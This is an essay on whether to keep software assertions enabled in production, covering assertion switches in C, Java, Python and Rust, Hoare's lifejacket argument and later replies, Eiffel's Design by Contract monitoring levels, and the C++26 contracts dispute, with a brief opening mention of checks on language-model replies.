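# Keeping assertions enabled in production software, and what the debate implies for checks on language-model outputs

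## What an assertion is and how it is switched off

An assertion is a condition in a program that should always be true when execution reaches it. If it is false, the program has a bug. Sutter, in *GotW #97 Solution*, part of his question-and-answer series on C++, traces the idea to Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann in 1947 and to Alan Turing in 1949. C, C++, Java, Python and Rust all let programmers write assertions with `assert` or something similar, and all five provide a way to switch off at least some of them.

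Programmers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether to turn assertions off once testing ends or leave them running in production, when the program is used for real work. The question has recently come up for ordinary programs that send requests to language models (systems that generate text in reply to text) and act on the replies. Somebody has to decide what the program should check in a reply and what it should do when the check fails.

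### A bank account with three assertions

The following Python code describes a bank account that keeps a balance and a transaction history, both in whole pounds. `withdraw` is a routine, a named block of code that other parts of the program can call.

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self, opening):
        self.balance = opening
        self.history = [opening]

    def withdraw(self, amount):
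        assert 0 < amount <= self.balance          # precondition
        before = self.balance
        self.balance = self.balance - amount
        self.history.append(-amount)
        assert self.balance == before - amount     # postcondition
        assert self.balance == sum(self.history)   # invariant
```

A precondition is what must hold before a routine runs. If the account holds 300 and another part of the program calls `withdraw(500)`, the first condition is false, so Python raises an error before any money moves. Unless other code intercepts the error, the program stops with a message that gives the line. The bug is in the calling code, which should not have made that request. If we delete that assertion and repeat the call, the balance drops to −200. Both remaining assertions pass, because 300 minus 500 is −200 and the history adds up to the same figure. The program carries on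 with an overdrawn account and reports no error. This is a silent failure, in which a program delivers a wrong result as if it were right.

A postcondition is a condition that must hold after the routine has run. Say a programmer introduces a fee of 2 and subtracts it inside `withdraw`. Taking 100 out of 300 now leaves 198 where the postcondition requires 200, so the program stops. This time the caller did nothing wrong. The bug is in `withdraw`, unless the bank wants the fee, in which case the assertion is out of date. Sutter describes a failed assertion as evidence of a bug "possibly in the assertion itself".

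The invariant must hold whenever other code can observe the account. Inside `withdraw` it is briefly false, between the line that changes the balance and the line that records the change. Suppose a `deposit` routine adds 50 to the balance but does not record it in the history, so the balance is 350 and the history totals 300. The error goes undetected until somebody withdraws 100. The first two assertions then pass and the third fails, because the balance is 250 and the history totals 200. The failure appears in `withdraw`, which is correct, one call after the bug in `deposit`. The same assertion at the end of `deposit` would have stopped the program where the mistake occurred.

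Programmers want assertions largely because they fail close to the mistake. Tratt points out in *Rust's Two Kinds of 'Assert' Make for Better Code* that the effects of a false assumption usually surface long after the program first violated it, and that a programmer can easily lose a day or more working backwards to the cause.

### Assertions and input validation

Customers do sometimes ask for 500 when they have 300. There is no bug in that, and the code that reads the customer's request has to expect it:

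```python
def handle_request(account, text):
    if not text.isdecimal() or not 0 < int(text) <= account.balance:
        return "Please enter an amount up to your balance."
    account.withdraw(int(text))
```

This is input validation, which checks data from outside the program, where bad values are normal. The condition is almost the same as the precondition of `withdraw`, but the `if` is part of the program's job, while the `assert` checks whether that job was done.

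*Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation* (Khlebnikov and Lakos, 2020), a paper for the C++ standards committee by two programmers at the financial-data company Bloomberg, distinguishes assertions, which it calls "defensive checks", from input validation. (The term has little to do with "defensive programming" in the sense used below.) A check is defensive if its condition must be true in any program without defects. Such a check is redundant, and an owner who has become confident enough in the program can remove it. If the truth of the condition depends on something outside the program, the check is input validation and has to stay in every version. Khlebnikov and Lakos add that a program should have fewer defects each year as developers fix them, but it will keep receiving malformed data at much the same rate.

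Khlebnikov and Lakos give a deliberately bad example of a public web server that uses `assert` to check each incoming request, including that it carries no more than 1,024 bytes of data. With assertions on, any stranger can halt the server by sending a larger request. With assertions off, the oversized request reaches code that relies on the limit. Neither setting is acceptable, because `assert` is the wrong tool for validating input. According to Khlebnikov and Lakos, Bloomberg's internal defect reports show that this confusion often causes major outages, but they give no counts and have no figures from other companies, so this is testimony from one very large user of C++. They also say that once a code base has enough validation in its assertions, its owners are afraid to switch any of them off, which seems quite plausible.

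Developers partly choose where the program ends and the outside begins. A configuration file that users can edit is input. Khlebnikov and Lakos would accept assertions on the same file's contents if the developers sealed it into a package with the program, tested the two together and never altered either one afterwards. If an engineer then edits the file by hand, however carefully, it becomes input again.

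Programmers also disagree about whether assertions should check preconditions. Khlebnikov and Lakos consider `assert` a reasonable way for a library to detect misuse by the programs that call it. Oracle's *Blocks, Statements, and Patterns*, the chapter of the Java language specification that defines `assert`, however, advises against using assertions to check the arguments of public methods (routines that any other code may call). A method's guarantees must hold whether assertions are on or off, and a bad argument should produce a specific error such as `IllegalArgumentException`. CMU SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, made this advice a rule in its Java coding standard. Under that rule, `withdraw` should check its precondition with an ordinary `if` that raises an error, and turning assertions off would not remove the check. A Java programmer and a C++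 programmer who argue about turning assertions off may therefore have different sets of checks in mind.

### The switches

In C and C++, `assert` is a macro, a piece of text that the compiler replaces with other text before it translates the program. Sutter gives the rule: the check runs only if the name `NDEBUG` is not set. A programmer who sets it, usually by adding `-DNDEBUG` to the compiler's command line, gets a program in which every standard `assert` has expanded to nothing. The condition leaves no trace in the finished file, and the only way to get it back is to compile again. C has no official notion of a release build, the version that developers compile for delivery, but as Tratt notes, many people take the phrase to imply `-DNDEBUG`. (Some projects go further and let the compiler treat the deleted condition as a fact it may optimise by, which is a riskier business than deletion.)

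Java turns assertions on or off when a program starts. The checks stay in the compiled files, but they are disabled by default in all packages and classes, according to *java*, Oracle's manual page for the command that launches Java programs. The option `-ea` turns assertions on and `-da` turns them off, for everything or for named parts, so an operator can enable them across a package except for one class. Java skips a disabled `assert` without evaluating its condition. Oracle says assertions are usually enabled during development and testing and disabled in deployment for performance.

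Python has the opposite default. Python's language reference defines `assert expression` as shorthand for this:

```python
if __debug__:
    if not expression:
        raise AssertionError
```

`__debug__` is true unless somebody starts Python with the option `-O`, which makes Python generate no code for the statement. That wording comes from an old edition, but snarky.ca's *Unravelling assertions* gives the same expansion for modern Python. For years the manual said that `-O` turned on "basic optimizations", which gave operators little warning that it would also remove checks. Python's *Clarify docs for -O and -OO command line options* (2018) replaced that phrase with a statement that `-O` removes assertions, and the summary of the change adds that this reduces file size, not running time. In a Python (2013) mailing-list thread, one developer guessed that the option existed to imitate C.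 Another participant said that he expected assertions not to run in production and hoped to keep some way of removing them.

Rust has two statements (strictly, macros). `debug_assert` works roughly like C's `assert`: it runs in debug builds, which Rust's build tool produces by default, and goes away in release builds. `assert` runs in both, and no setting disables it. Tratt credits this split with changing his habits. He uses `debug_assert` freely for assumptions about how he has structured his own code, since ordinary testing will probably expose a mistake there. He is less sure of his assumptions about the world, for instance that no item in a warehouse has an empty barcode. Testers run debug builds and customers run release builds, so with a single removable `assert` the assumptions he trusts least would go unchecked exactly where they are most likely to fail. He keeps the permanent `assert`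 for those. (If the barcode comes straight from a scanner, Khlebnikov and Lakos would presumably call the check input validation, and the two positions end up close together.)

### Conditions that do work

Removing an assertion is safe only if evaluating its condition doesn't change the program's state. Khlebnikov and Lakos give the example of a routine that adds a field to a table. Its only line is an `assert` whose condition inserts the field and tests whether the insertion succeeded. The routine works in a debug build, but under `-DNDEBUG` the compiler deletes the line, so the field is never inserted and the table stays empty without any error. The fix is to perform the insertion first, store its result in a variable, and assert the variable.

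CMU SEI's *EXP06-J. Expressions used in assertions must not produce side effects* gives the Java version, `assert names.remove(null)`, which deletes an empty entry from a list only when assertions are on. Experienced programmers make such mistakes too. Tratt admits to having made one more than once, by pasting `l[i++]` into an assertion. That expression reads a list item and also advances the counter `i`, so the release and debug builds end up reading different items. He has heard of at least one organisation that banned assertions because of this problem.

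Khlebnikov and Lakos tolerate harmless side effects in a condition, such as printing a message or briefly borrowing memory, because the program's required behaviour is the same without them. Oracle includes a sample program that deliberately uses a side effect to report whether assertions are on. It sets a variable `enabled` to false and then executes `assert enabled = true`, where the single equals sign assigns a value instead of comparing two. The variable ends up true only if assertions are on.

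A team that ships without assertions should therefore also test without them. Khlebnikov and Lakos recommend running the integration tests a second time with the checks disabled, since tests with assertions on cannot expose this kind of bug.

### What can happen when a check fails

When an assertion fails, C's `assert` prints the failed condition and aborts the program. Python and Java raise an exception, an error that travels up through the calling routines until some code handles it or the program stops. Oracle intends programs not to catch Java's `AssertionError`, though the language permits it. A program can also log the failure and continue, or ignore the condition, as happens when a switch has removed the check. Eiffel and C++26 offer finer-grained options.

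Sutter argues that a program should normally stop when an assertion fails. The failure means that the program is in a state nobody designed it to handle, so there is no point in reporting an error to the calling code, which is no better prepared. Khlebnikov and Lakos add that code for recovering from a bug runs only when there is a bug, so it is hard to test and likely to contain bugs of its own. They make one exception for new assertions added to software that has worked for years, where it can be sensible to report a failure and carry on.

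A programmer can combine an assertion with a fallback. In one of Sutter's examples, a routine asserts that its argument is not zero, then uses an ordinary `if` to return an error value when the argument is zero. The assertion exposes the bug during testing, and the `if` limits the damage in a release build, where the assertion is gone.

The two halves of that example illustrate defensive and offensive programming. Defensive programming means writing code that "expects trouble and deals with it", according to an SAP (2006) community blog. Offensive programming means writing code that fails immediately and visibly when one of its internal assumptions is false. A defensive `withdraw` might refuse an impossible amount and return, while an offensive one halts. But an offensive routine needs its assertions enabled. Without them, it neither halts nor handles the error, as with the balance of −200.

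A team can also keep assertions enabled on only some of its machines. Khlebnikov and Lakos give the example of a data centre with 100 machines, where a new version goes first to one machine with assertions enabled, then spreads in waves. A faster build without assertions follows, replacing the checked build on all but a few machines, which keep it permanently to sample live traffic.

The dispute is over whether a program that has passed its tests should, by default, keep checking itself once people depend on it. In October 2025 Arnold Robbins, who maintains gawk, a widely used text-processing tool, asked this on a mailing list about the history of Unix. He had just tracked down a bug that showed up only because the Windows version of gawk is compiled without `NDEBUG`, the setting that turns assertions off. The regular Unix build sets it, a habit that made sense on the tiny machines of the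 1970s, and he was starting to think he should stop. In *To NDEBUG or not to NDEBUG, that is the question*, Cole (2025) replied that assertions are like a life preserver in open water.

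## Hoare's lifejacket argument and the case for removing checks

Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who invented quicksort, asked in *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973) what we would think of a sailing enthusiast who wears his lifejacket while training on dry land but "takes it off as soon as he goes to sea".

### What Hoare was attacking

Hoare was writing about the design of programming languages, and the checks he meant were what he called security checks, not assertions. In his view, a good compiler catches as many mistakes as it can before the program runs. Any that it misses should take little computation to detect during the run, and none should have effects that a programmer cannot explain in terms of the language. The classic example is a check on a subscript, the number that picks one item out of an array (a numbered list of values). If an array has ten items and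 a faulty program tries to write to item 12, a subscript check stops it. Without the check, the program overwrites whatever is in that part of memory, and it may fail much later in a way that makes no sense.

Some designers left these checks to a separate "checkout" compiler, which programmers used for debugging and then replaced with the standard one. Hoare objected that the two compilers were often not equally reliable. Nobody could guarantee that they would give the same results, least of all for a subtly incorrect program, and when they differed the programmer had nothing to help him find the mistake. He also complained that the debugging compiler was slow and that a large program might not fit into the computer alongside it. His last objection, which he illustrated with the lifejacket, was that it is absurd to check test runs elaborately, when nobody trusts their results, and then remove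 the checks from production runs, where a wrong result could be expensive or disastrous.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hoare responded to some designers' argument that slow programs no longer mattered because computers were getting cheaper. He would accept that as an excuse for losing ten or twenty percent of a program's speed, or even thirty or forty, but not for a factor of two or more. He was writing about inefficiency in general and did not mention checks here, though the figures presumably cover them. He also wrote that if anyone is to introduce inefficiency, it should be the programmer and not the language designer. Someone who wants removable checks could reasonably quote that line.

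### Elliott's customers and Microsoft's programmers

Hoare (1980) supported the argument with experience in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture. In the early 1960s he designed a compiler for the language Algol 60 at Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. Programs it compiled checked every subscript against both ends of the array on every use. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch these checks off in production, for speed. They unanimously urged it not to provide one, because they already knew how often subscript errors occurred in production runs. Hoare added that in any respectable branch of engineering, the law would long ago have forbidden leaving out such checks.

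The customers chose to use time and memory on checks even though their computers had so little memory that a program one word too long could not run. But Hoare does not give the number of customers or errors. A subscript check is also easier to trust than an assertion. The compiler generates it, and writing to item 12 of a ten-item array is always a mistake, whereas a programmer who writes an assertion can get the condition wrong.

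Hoare's later account was milder. He returned to industry in 1999, joining Microsoft, where the code of Office contained, by one count, more than a quarter of a million assertions. Programmers used them mainly as test oracles, to detect whether a program under test had failed. Teams ran huge sets of tests overnight, and when an assertion failed, the program's state was saved for a programmer to examine the next morning. Teams often left the assertions out of the version they shipped, partly for speed and partly because a diagnostic message would have confused a customer who was in the middle of some work. Hoare did not object, though he thought that ideally developers would omit only the assertions they had proved. Many teams did keep assertions in shipped code and used them to trigger recovery. A failed assertion raised an exception, and other code then did whatever seemed reasonable from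 the customer's point of view. Continuing without recovery, in a situation nobody had tested, would have carried a grave risk of a crash.

### The premises of the analogy

Spelled out, the lifejacket argument needs four premises:

1. An undetected error costs more in production than in testing.
2. Some bugs survive testing, so the check will have something to catch.
3. The check is cheap compared with the damage it prevents.
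4. Stopping at a failed check does less harm than continuing.

The sailor's case easily satisfies all four. The sea is more dangerous than the land, trained sailors still fall in, a lifejacket weighs little, and floating is better than drowning. But a lifejacket won't cause a sailor to fall overboard, whereas a wrong assertion may halt a program that was working.

We can put most of this into one inequality. Let *p* be the number of times a year that a bug makes the condition false, and *f* the number of times it is false although the program is working properly. Let *C* be the harm from continuing after a bug, *S* the harm from stopping, and *k* the yearly cost of running the check. The check is worth keeping if

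*p* × (*C* − *S*) > *k* + *f* × *S*

In an invented example, a bug triggers the assertion twice a year, a wrong result costs £10,000, a stop costs £1,000 and the check uses £500 of computer time a year. The left side is £18,000, so the check pays for itself unless it raises more than 17 false alarms a year. If a stop costs as much as a wrong result, the left side is zero, and the check isn't worth running however cheap it is.

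The inequality leaves out the harm done by errors in testing, so the argument depends less on the first premise than it seems to. The analogy is also weakest at this premise. A lifejacket is useless on dry land, but an assertion is most useful in testing, when a crash harms nobody and a programmer is there to read the message. A team can therefore want assertions in testing and not in production without being absurd, if one of the other premises fails for its program.

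### The case for removal

In August 2008 Andrew Marlow, a C++ programmer, asked on a newsgroup why he so rarely saw assertions in real projects. The thread became a long argument about whether to keep assertions enabled in production, and the people who wanted them removed made a better case than one would expect from Hoare's lifejacket argument.

They began with speed. One participant described a program that looks up entries in a sorted table by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step. With a million entries, a lookup takes about 20 comparisons. Asserting that the table is sorted takes nearly a million, because the program must compare every entry with its neighbour. Another participant described a programmer who replaces a slow method with a fast one and asserts that both give the same answer. With that assertion left in, the program runs both methods and is slower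 than before the change. Both checks are excellent for testing but too slow to ship. Assertions can also slow down a whole program. SQLite, a widely used database library, runs about three times slower with its assertions on, far beyond the loss Hoare would tolerate.

Dave Abrahams, who worked on the Boost collection of C++ libraries, argued that a programmer who knows an assertion will stay in the shipped program may decide not to write it. Dave Harris, another participant, went further and said that if a team's product runs fast enough with its assertions enabled, the team isn't yet checking enough. Their argument is probably the best one for removal, because it concerns the quality of the testing as well as the speed of the product. If Abrahams is right, a team that insists on permanent checks will write fewer of them, and some bugs that testing would have exposed will reach the customer.

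People also lose work when a program crashes. One participant's company ran long reports covering many types of financial security. When an assertion was false for a new type, the report stopped and hours of computing were wasted. Marlow had worked on a server with thousands of users, where one failed assertion in one command would have disconnected all of them. He admitted to a political motive too, since every restart raised a trouble ticket and his group would quickly have got a bad name.

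A failed check may concern something unimportant. One participant in the debate gave the example of a program that divides by zero, carries the meaningless result through a few more calculations, perhaps prints it, and never uses it again. The participant argued that the error would have gone away, whereas an assertion would have stopped the program, perhaps before it saved somebody's work.

Finally, the assertion may be wrong, as the bank's postcondition would be if the bank decided to charge a fee. If the fee applies only abroad and nobody tests a foreign withdrawal, customers abroad will get an error instead of their money unless assertions are turned off.

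### Bright's and Cro's replies

Walter Bright, who writes compilers for C, C++ and D, took part in the thread and then set out his position in an essay, *Assertions in Production Code* (Bright, 2008). The essay draws on his first job, designing flight control systems for airliners. *You Must Fix Your Asserts* (Cro, 2026) is the most recent full statement of the same side. Cro is VP of Community at the Zig Software Foundation, which supports the Zig programming language.

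A Zig programmer normally chooses between two kinds of build. In a checked build, a failed assertion stops the program. In an unchecked build, the compiler assumes the condition is true and uses that assumption to make the program faster. In Cro's example, a routine converts every operation of type *a* into type *b* and then looks up a cost, which is 50 for *b* and 100 for *c*. The entry for *a* is a marker meaning that this case is impossible. If somebody breaks the conversion, the checked build stops at the marker. The unchecked build currently gives *a* the cost of one of the other types, but another version of the compiler might do something else. A third option, which `NDEBUG` provides in C, is to delete the check without using the condition to speed up the program. Cro considers this "irredeemably bad".

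Cro points to projects whose assertions pass every test and then fail in production. Bright lists the claim that tested code has no bugs among the arguments for removing checks, and it is the easiest to answer. Aircraft companies treat every part as suspect, including software that many people have read line by line. Their engineers ask what happens if a part fails, and if the plane would crash, they keep working on the design.

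In a more careful version of the argument, developers remove an assertion only after proving it. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the language Eiffel, also considers removal legitimate in that case. SQLite comes close to this. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text*, developers write `ALWAYS` or `NEVER` instead of `assert` when they believe a condition but have no proof, or when the proof is complicated or might not survive changes elsewhere. In a test build, a false `ALWAYS` stops the program. In a release build, it passes the actual value to the surrounding code, which must handle it. Nobody can test that code properly, so the documentation recommends keeping it very simple, for example by returning from the routine. This answers Hoare's original complaint well, because the shipped program still has protection wherever the developers are unsure.

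A user raised SQLite as a counterexample in a forum thread also called *You Must Fix Your Asserts*. Cro replied that he trusted SQLite's developers, so he would happily let the compiler optimise as if their disabled assertions were true. He accepted that SQLite's particular goals might justify disabling assertions, but still thought it a bad idea for ordinary software.

**Checks are slow.** Bright accepts a five percent slowdown in his own compilers and says the checks have been well worth it, but he would not ship the check that compares the old method with the new one. Cro would keep slow assertions for debug builds. Neither defends keeping every check, so they disagree with Abrahams and Harris only about the many fast assertions, such as a test that a number is not zero, which a single switch like `NDEBUG` removes along with the slow ones.

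For these, Cro argues that you should keep the checks if misbehaviour would be so harmful that you won't risk it. If speed matters enough to take that risk, he thinks you should let the compiler exploit the conditions, because merely deleting the checks loses speed and makes you feel safer than you are. This argument is weakest in assuming that deletion and exploitation are about equally dangerous. Cro supports that assumption with SQL injection, an attack in which a stranger slips database commands into a program through ordinary input, without corrupting its memory. He also mentions Ghostty, a terminal program whose developers ship unchecked builds. Its only two relatively serious published vulnerabilities let attackers run commands, and neither involved memory corruption. These cases show that a program can go badly wrong without the optimiser causing it, but not that this is as likely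 as when the compiler exploits the conditions. A team that wants neither crashes nor optimiser surprises could reasonably delete its checks, as long as it understands that they will no longer warn it of errors.

**Stopping loses people's work.** Bright answers that a program need not simply abort when an assertion fails. It can save the work in progress, warn the user that the results are unreliable, switch to a backup, restart from a known good state, or enter a safe mode and wait for instructions. All of these responses require the check, but some also require a backup or a saved state. Bright's airliners have several computers checking one another, unlike a word processor on a laptop. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends partly on the system around the program.

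As a compromise, Marlow had made failed assertions in his server raise an exception, which code at the top level of the command caught and reported as an internal error. One user lost one request, and the others stayed connected. Andrei Alexandrescu did much the same with a speech recogniser that ran for about eight hours in batches of a few minutes each. When a batch failed, he dropped it and went on to the next. Abrahams was doubtful, because the clean-up after an exception runs on data that may already be corrupt. Alexandrescu said their answers probably depended on their jobs, and that it is sensible for somebody like Bright, who writes compilers, to stop as soon as anything looks wrong.

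Cro first presented stopping as the right default and said little about milder responses. A day later he added a note accepting that an assertion may log its failure and let the program continue if a crash would be worse and a person will read the log. He insists that this differs from turning assertions off, because someone still learns of the failure. In the forum thread, a former developer of Knot Resolver, a server that looks up internet addresses, described a variant in which the program splits into two copies when an assertion fails. One copy aborts at once and leaves a record of its memory for the developers, while the other logs the failure and continues as best it can. A separate check, which no setting can disable, stops the server when recovery isn't practical.

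**The data may not matter.** Bright replied sarcastically to the division by zero that if the program does not care about the value, the programmer should set it to zero and skip the division, which would be even faster. Nevin Liber, another participant, said that the value might equally be your bank balance, and that nobody can know whether ignoring the failure will be harmless or deadly. A participant who signed himself Carl gave a possible worst case, in which a customer calls to say that the software has produced wrong financial reports for four months and the company has lost $4 million.

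Carl's story and the harmless division by zero were invented. Both sides were guessing what share of violated assumptions have no consequences, and nobody in the thread had counted.

**The assertion may be wrong.** Cro adds a new point, that programmers still rely on a wrong assertion even when it is removed from the release build. Suppose a routine begins by asserting that the object it receives has already been started. In a rare case it hasn't, but no test covers that case, and the check is off in production, so no customer complains. Later, a second programmer adds a step that would be dangerous for an object that hasn't been started. She correctly infers from the assertion that the step is safe, and adds an assertion of her own, which passes every test because the first one does. The program may now have a security hole.

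Cro alludes to a well-known project whose assertions fail in production, probably Bun, a program for running JavaScript. In the forum thread *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust*, one participant says that a team in this position should ship checked builds because customers' crashes will then produce usable bug reports, though this is hard on the customers. The example of the unstarted thing gives a strong reason to find out that an assertion is false, but a log entry would also reveal it, as Cro concedes in an added note. This reply therefore supports premise two better than premise four.

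### Evidence that would test the premises

The second premise, that bugs survive testing, is an empirical claim. A team could ship assertions that only log failures, count the failures over a year, and examine each one to see whether the program or the assertion was at fault. That would give both *p* and *f* in the inequality. A team that has removed its assertions cannot collect these figures, and its experience that the program "works fine without them" is very weak evidence.

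One can test the third premise by running the same program with and without its checks and comparing the times. Abrahams's point is harder to test. One could compare the number of assertions in projects that ship with them enabled and projects that don't, but such projects differ in many other ways, and a careful team might both write more assertions and keep them on.

Testing the fourth premise requires an experiment. A researcher could insert faults into programs, run each program once with failed checks halting it and once with execution continuing, and compare how often the result is right, wrong or missing. This would measure how often errors fade away, which people now guess at. The experiment would have to include both programs that can recover from saved state and programs that can't, because most of the disagreement between Bright and his opponents concerns that difference.

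The first premise, and the sizes of *C* and *S*, depend partly on facts and partly on what people care about. Records of past failures can show how long an outage lasted or how much money a wrong result cost, but not how many hours of outage are as bad as one leak of private data. Discussing the outage at the internet company Cloudflare in *Assert in production*, dtornow says that the answer depends on your priorities, and that for many systems wrong behaviour is worse than no service. Carl thought that who owned the data mattered most. Alexandrescu was working on his own data, so he knew how a corrupted result might have come about and could decide to accept it. A customer has not made that decision and usually won't know that it was possible.

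## Design by Contract in Eiffel and C++26

C and C++ programmers mostly have one switch, `NDEBUG`, for all their standard assertions, while Bertrand Meyer's language Eiffel has five settings. Eiffel also comes with a theory that Meyer calls Design by Contract, in which every routine uses assertions to state what it requires from the code that calls it and what it guarantees in return. C++26, the next version of the C++ standard, adopts much of this idea. A dispute over whether a build setting should be able to disable all of its contract checks has delayed the standard's publication.

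### A contract for deposits

*ET*, the tutorial on Eiffel's website, uses a bank account much like the Python one. Its routine for deposits looks like this, without the labels that name each condition:

```eiffel
deposit (sum: INTEGER)
    require
        sum >= 0
    do
        ...
    ensure
        balance = old balance + sum
        deposit_count = old deposit_count + 1
    end
```

The precondition follows `require` and the postcondition follows `ensure`. The expression `old balance` means the balance when the routine started. The account also has an invariant, which is that the balance equals the total of a list of deposits. Meyer calls the calling code the client and the routine the supplier, and the contract gives each of them something to do and something to rely on:

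| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Pass an amount that is not negative | Gets an updated balance and list |
| Supplier | Update the balance and the list | Need not handle negative amounts |

*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) compares a software contract to one with a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier owes the customer nothing. But if the customer has met the listed conditions, the courier can't add new ones.

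The contract also shows where the bug is when a check fails. If a caller runs `deposit(-50)`, the precondition fails and the bug is in the caller, because the contract doesn't require `deposit` to handle negative amounts. If the caller passes 50 and the balance rises by 48, the postcondition fails and the bug is in `deposit`. A broken invariant is also the supplier's fault, since every routine that outside code can call must restore the invariant before it returns. Eiffel adds the invariant to all these routines automatically. With full checking, it would have caught the unrecorded deposit in the Python account immediately rather than during a later withdrawal.

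Assigning blame this way assumes that the contract is up to date, which the bank's postcondition was not after the new fee. The assumption is usually reasonable, because whoever maintains a routine probably maintains its contract too.

### In the precondition or in the body, never both

Meyer's rule is that a programmer may put a condition in a routine's precondition or test it with an `if` in the routine's body, but must never do both. His example is a routine that attaches a new node to a tree. If the precondition requires the node to exist, the body should use the node without checking. If the programmer wants the routine to accept a missing node, the body should handle that case and the precondition should omit the requirement. Meyer calls the first style "demanding" and the second "tolerant". He leaves the choice to the programmer, though he reports that the demanding style has worked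 well in Eiffel's libraries.

The rule contradicts the textbook advice on defensive programming, which was to add checks even where the caller had already made them, on the grounds that an extra check can do no harm. Meyer argues that redundant checks do harm because each one adds code that can itself go wrong and so seems to need checks of its own. He thinks that complexity is the worst obstacle to reliable software, and that many programs have so much error-checking code that a reader can hardly find the code that does the useful work.

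The client doesn't always have to test the condition either. It can use an `if` before the call, as `handle_request` did for the Python account, but it doesn't need to if earlier code already guarantees that the amount is positive. The precondition must still be something the client could test. If a routine required a hidden counter to be above zero, no caller could be sure of meeting that requirement.

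Sutter's routine that asserts its argument is not zero, and then handles zero anyway, breaks Meyer's rule. So does SQLite's `ALWAYS`. Both repeat the test because the assertion will not stop the program in the release build, and the rule looks much less attractive when assertions are disabled. If a programmer follows it and then turns checking off, nothing in `deposit` tests for a negative amount. A call to `deposit(-50)` lowers the balance by 50, adds −50 to the list, and leaves the invariant true. The call has made a withdrawal without reporting an error or applying any limit that `withdraw` would have enforced.

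### Five levels of monitoring

Eiffel's compiler can turn contracts into checks that run with the program, which Eiffel programmers call assertion monitoring. There are five levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- `no` runs no checks.
- `require` checks preconditions when a routine starts.
- `ensure` also checks postconditions when the routine finishes.
- `invariant` also checks class invariants at the start and finish of calls from outside.
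- `all` also checks assertions within a routine, including those about its loops.

A developer can set the level for each class (a type of object, such as an account, together with its routines) or choose a default for a group of classes or the whole program. In the account example, the `require` level catches `deposit(-50)` but misses a deposit of 50 that adds only 48, which the `ensure` level catches. If `deposit` updates the balance and the count correctly but leaves the deposit off the list, both postconditions hold, and only the `invariant` and `all` levels catch the error.

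The default is `require` because Eiffel programmers are supposed to reuse a lot of library code. A library such as EiffelBase has usually had more testing and more users than the application that calls it. A new bug is therefore more likely to be in the application, and it will often reach the library as a bad argument. Checking the library's preconditions catches such mistakes even if the application's programmer wrote no contracts.

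This reasoning is weaker for the application's own classes, which are as new as the code that calls them. Suppose an account starts at zero, a customer pays in 50, and a faulty `deposit` adds only 48. If the calling code then tries to withdraw the full 50, the precondition of `withdraw` fails. Under `require`, this failure is the first sign of trouble, and it looks like the caller's bug. Somebody then has to trace it back to `deposit`, the kind of search that assertions are meant to prevent.

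### Why Meyer thinks switching off is legitimate

*ET* starts from the premise that a failed assertion always means a bug. If a program has no bugs, its assertions always hold, so it behaves the same whether monitoring is on or off. Developers can therefore control monitoring with a compiler option, which they could not do with input validation.

This argument is sound as long as evaluating the conditions has no side effects. But a program with no bugs also behaves the same way with monitoring left on, only more slowly, so the argument shows that developers may use the switch but not which way they should set it.

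In a program with bugs, the setting matters exactly when a bug makes an assertion false. At `no`, all three faulty deposits go through. One customer has lost 50, another has lost 2, and a third has a balance that disagrees with the list. At `all`, the program raises an exception each time, before anyone relies on the result. In the inequality from Hoare's side of the debate, Meyer's correct program is the case where *p* and *f* are both zero. The check isn't worth keeping in that case because only *k*, the overhead of running it, is left. A team could use this as a reason to remove checks from a real program only if it knew that *p* was zero or very close to it.

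*ET* itself gives good reason to doubt that teams know a tested program has no bugs left. Surprisingly often, the assertion that fails during development is one the developer added just in case, convinced that it could never fail. If developers are so often wrong about a single condition, they can also be wrong about the whole program.

Disabling postcondition checks also conflicts with Eiffel's treatment of exceptions. A routine must either fulfil its contract or fail and cause an exception in its caller. It may have a `rescue` clause, which can put the object back in order and try again, but if that doesn't work, the caller must still receive an exception. According to *ET*, the worst possible outcome is a routine that misses its contract and returns as if nothing had happened. With assertion monitoring set to `no` or `require`, a routine that breaks its own postcondition does this unless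 something else raises an exception.

Even so, *ET* advises that teams should usually turn monitoring off or reduce it to `require` when they release a final version. The choice depends on speed, how much harm mistakes could do, and how far the team trusts the product. Developers should always write the program assuming that monitoring will eventually be off, so that they do not become careless.

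Design by Contract therefore does not fully support Hoare's case for keeping checks on in production. An Eiffel team that follows the usual advice may disable some or all of its checks at release. Eiffel's default is still more cautious than Java's, because a team that leaves the settings alone keeps its precondition checks.

### Four evaluation semantics in C++26

C++26 lets programmers write `pre` and `post` conditions on a function, which is C++'s word for a routine, and `contract_assert` conditions inside it. Eiffel's levels determine which conditions a program checks. The choice in C++26 is about what happens at a check, which the standard calls its evaluation semantic. Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable*, summarise the four possibilities:

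| Semantic | What happens if the condition is false |
|---|---|
| ignore | The program continues |
| observe | The program calls a violation handler, then continues |
| enforce | The program calls the handler, then terminates |
| quick-enforce | The program terminates immediately |

The violation handler is a function that handles the failure, for example by logging it. Under enforce, it can also throw an exception, so the program need not terminate. Marlow could have used this to drop one user's request and keep his server running. None of the four matches Cro's unchecked build, where the compiler assumes the condition is true and optimises accordingly.

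think-cell's *Trip Report*, which the software company published after the committee's meeting in Hagenberg, Austria, gives uses for the milder settings. With observe, a team can collect all the violated preconditions in a log and fix them one at a time. Ignore is for checks that are too expensive, such as the sorted-table test that also came up in the 2008 newsgroup thread.

The implementation, in practice the compiler and its settings, decides which semantic applies each time the program reaches a contract. In the design that the committee adopted in February 2025, a function's author could not choose the semantic, so the same `pre` could stop one program and do nothing in another. think-cell objected that library authors could not use contracts as a safety feature because nobody could rely on the checks running.

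### Romania asks for a check that nobody can disable

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the C++ standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on drafts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *SoV and Collated Comments* (2025) lists 19 national bodies that commented on the C++26 draft that year. In *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, Neațu (2026) counts more than 20 comments about contracts. Romania objected in comment RO 2-056 that code authors had no reliable way to make a contract stop the program.

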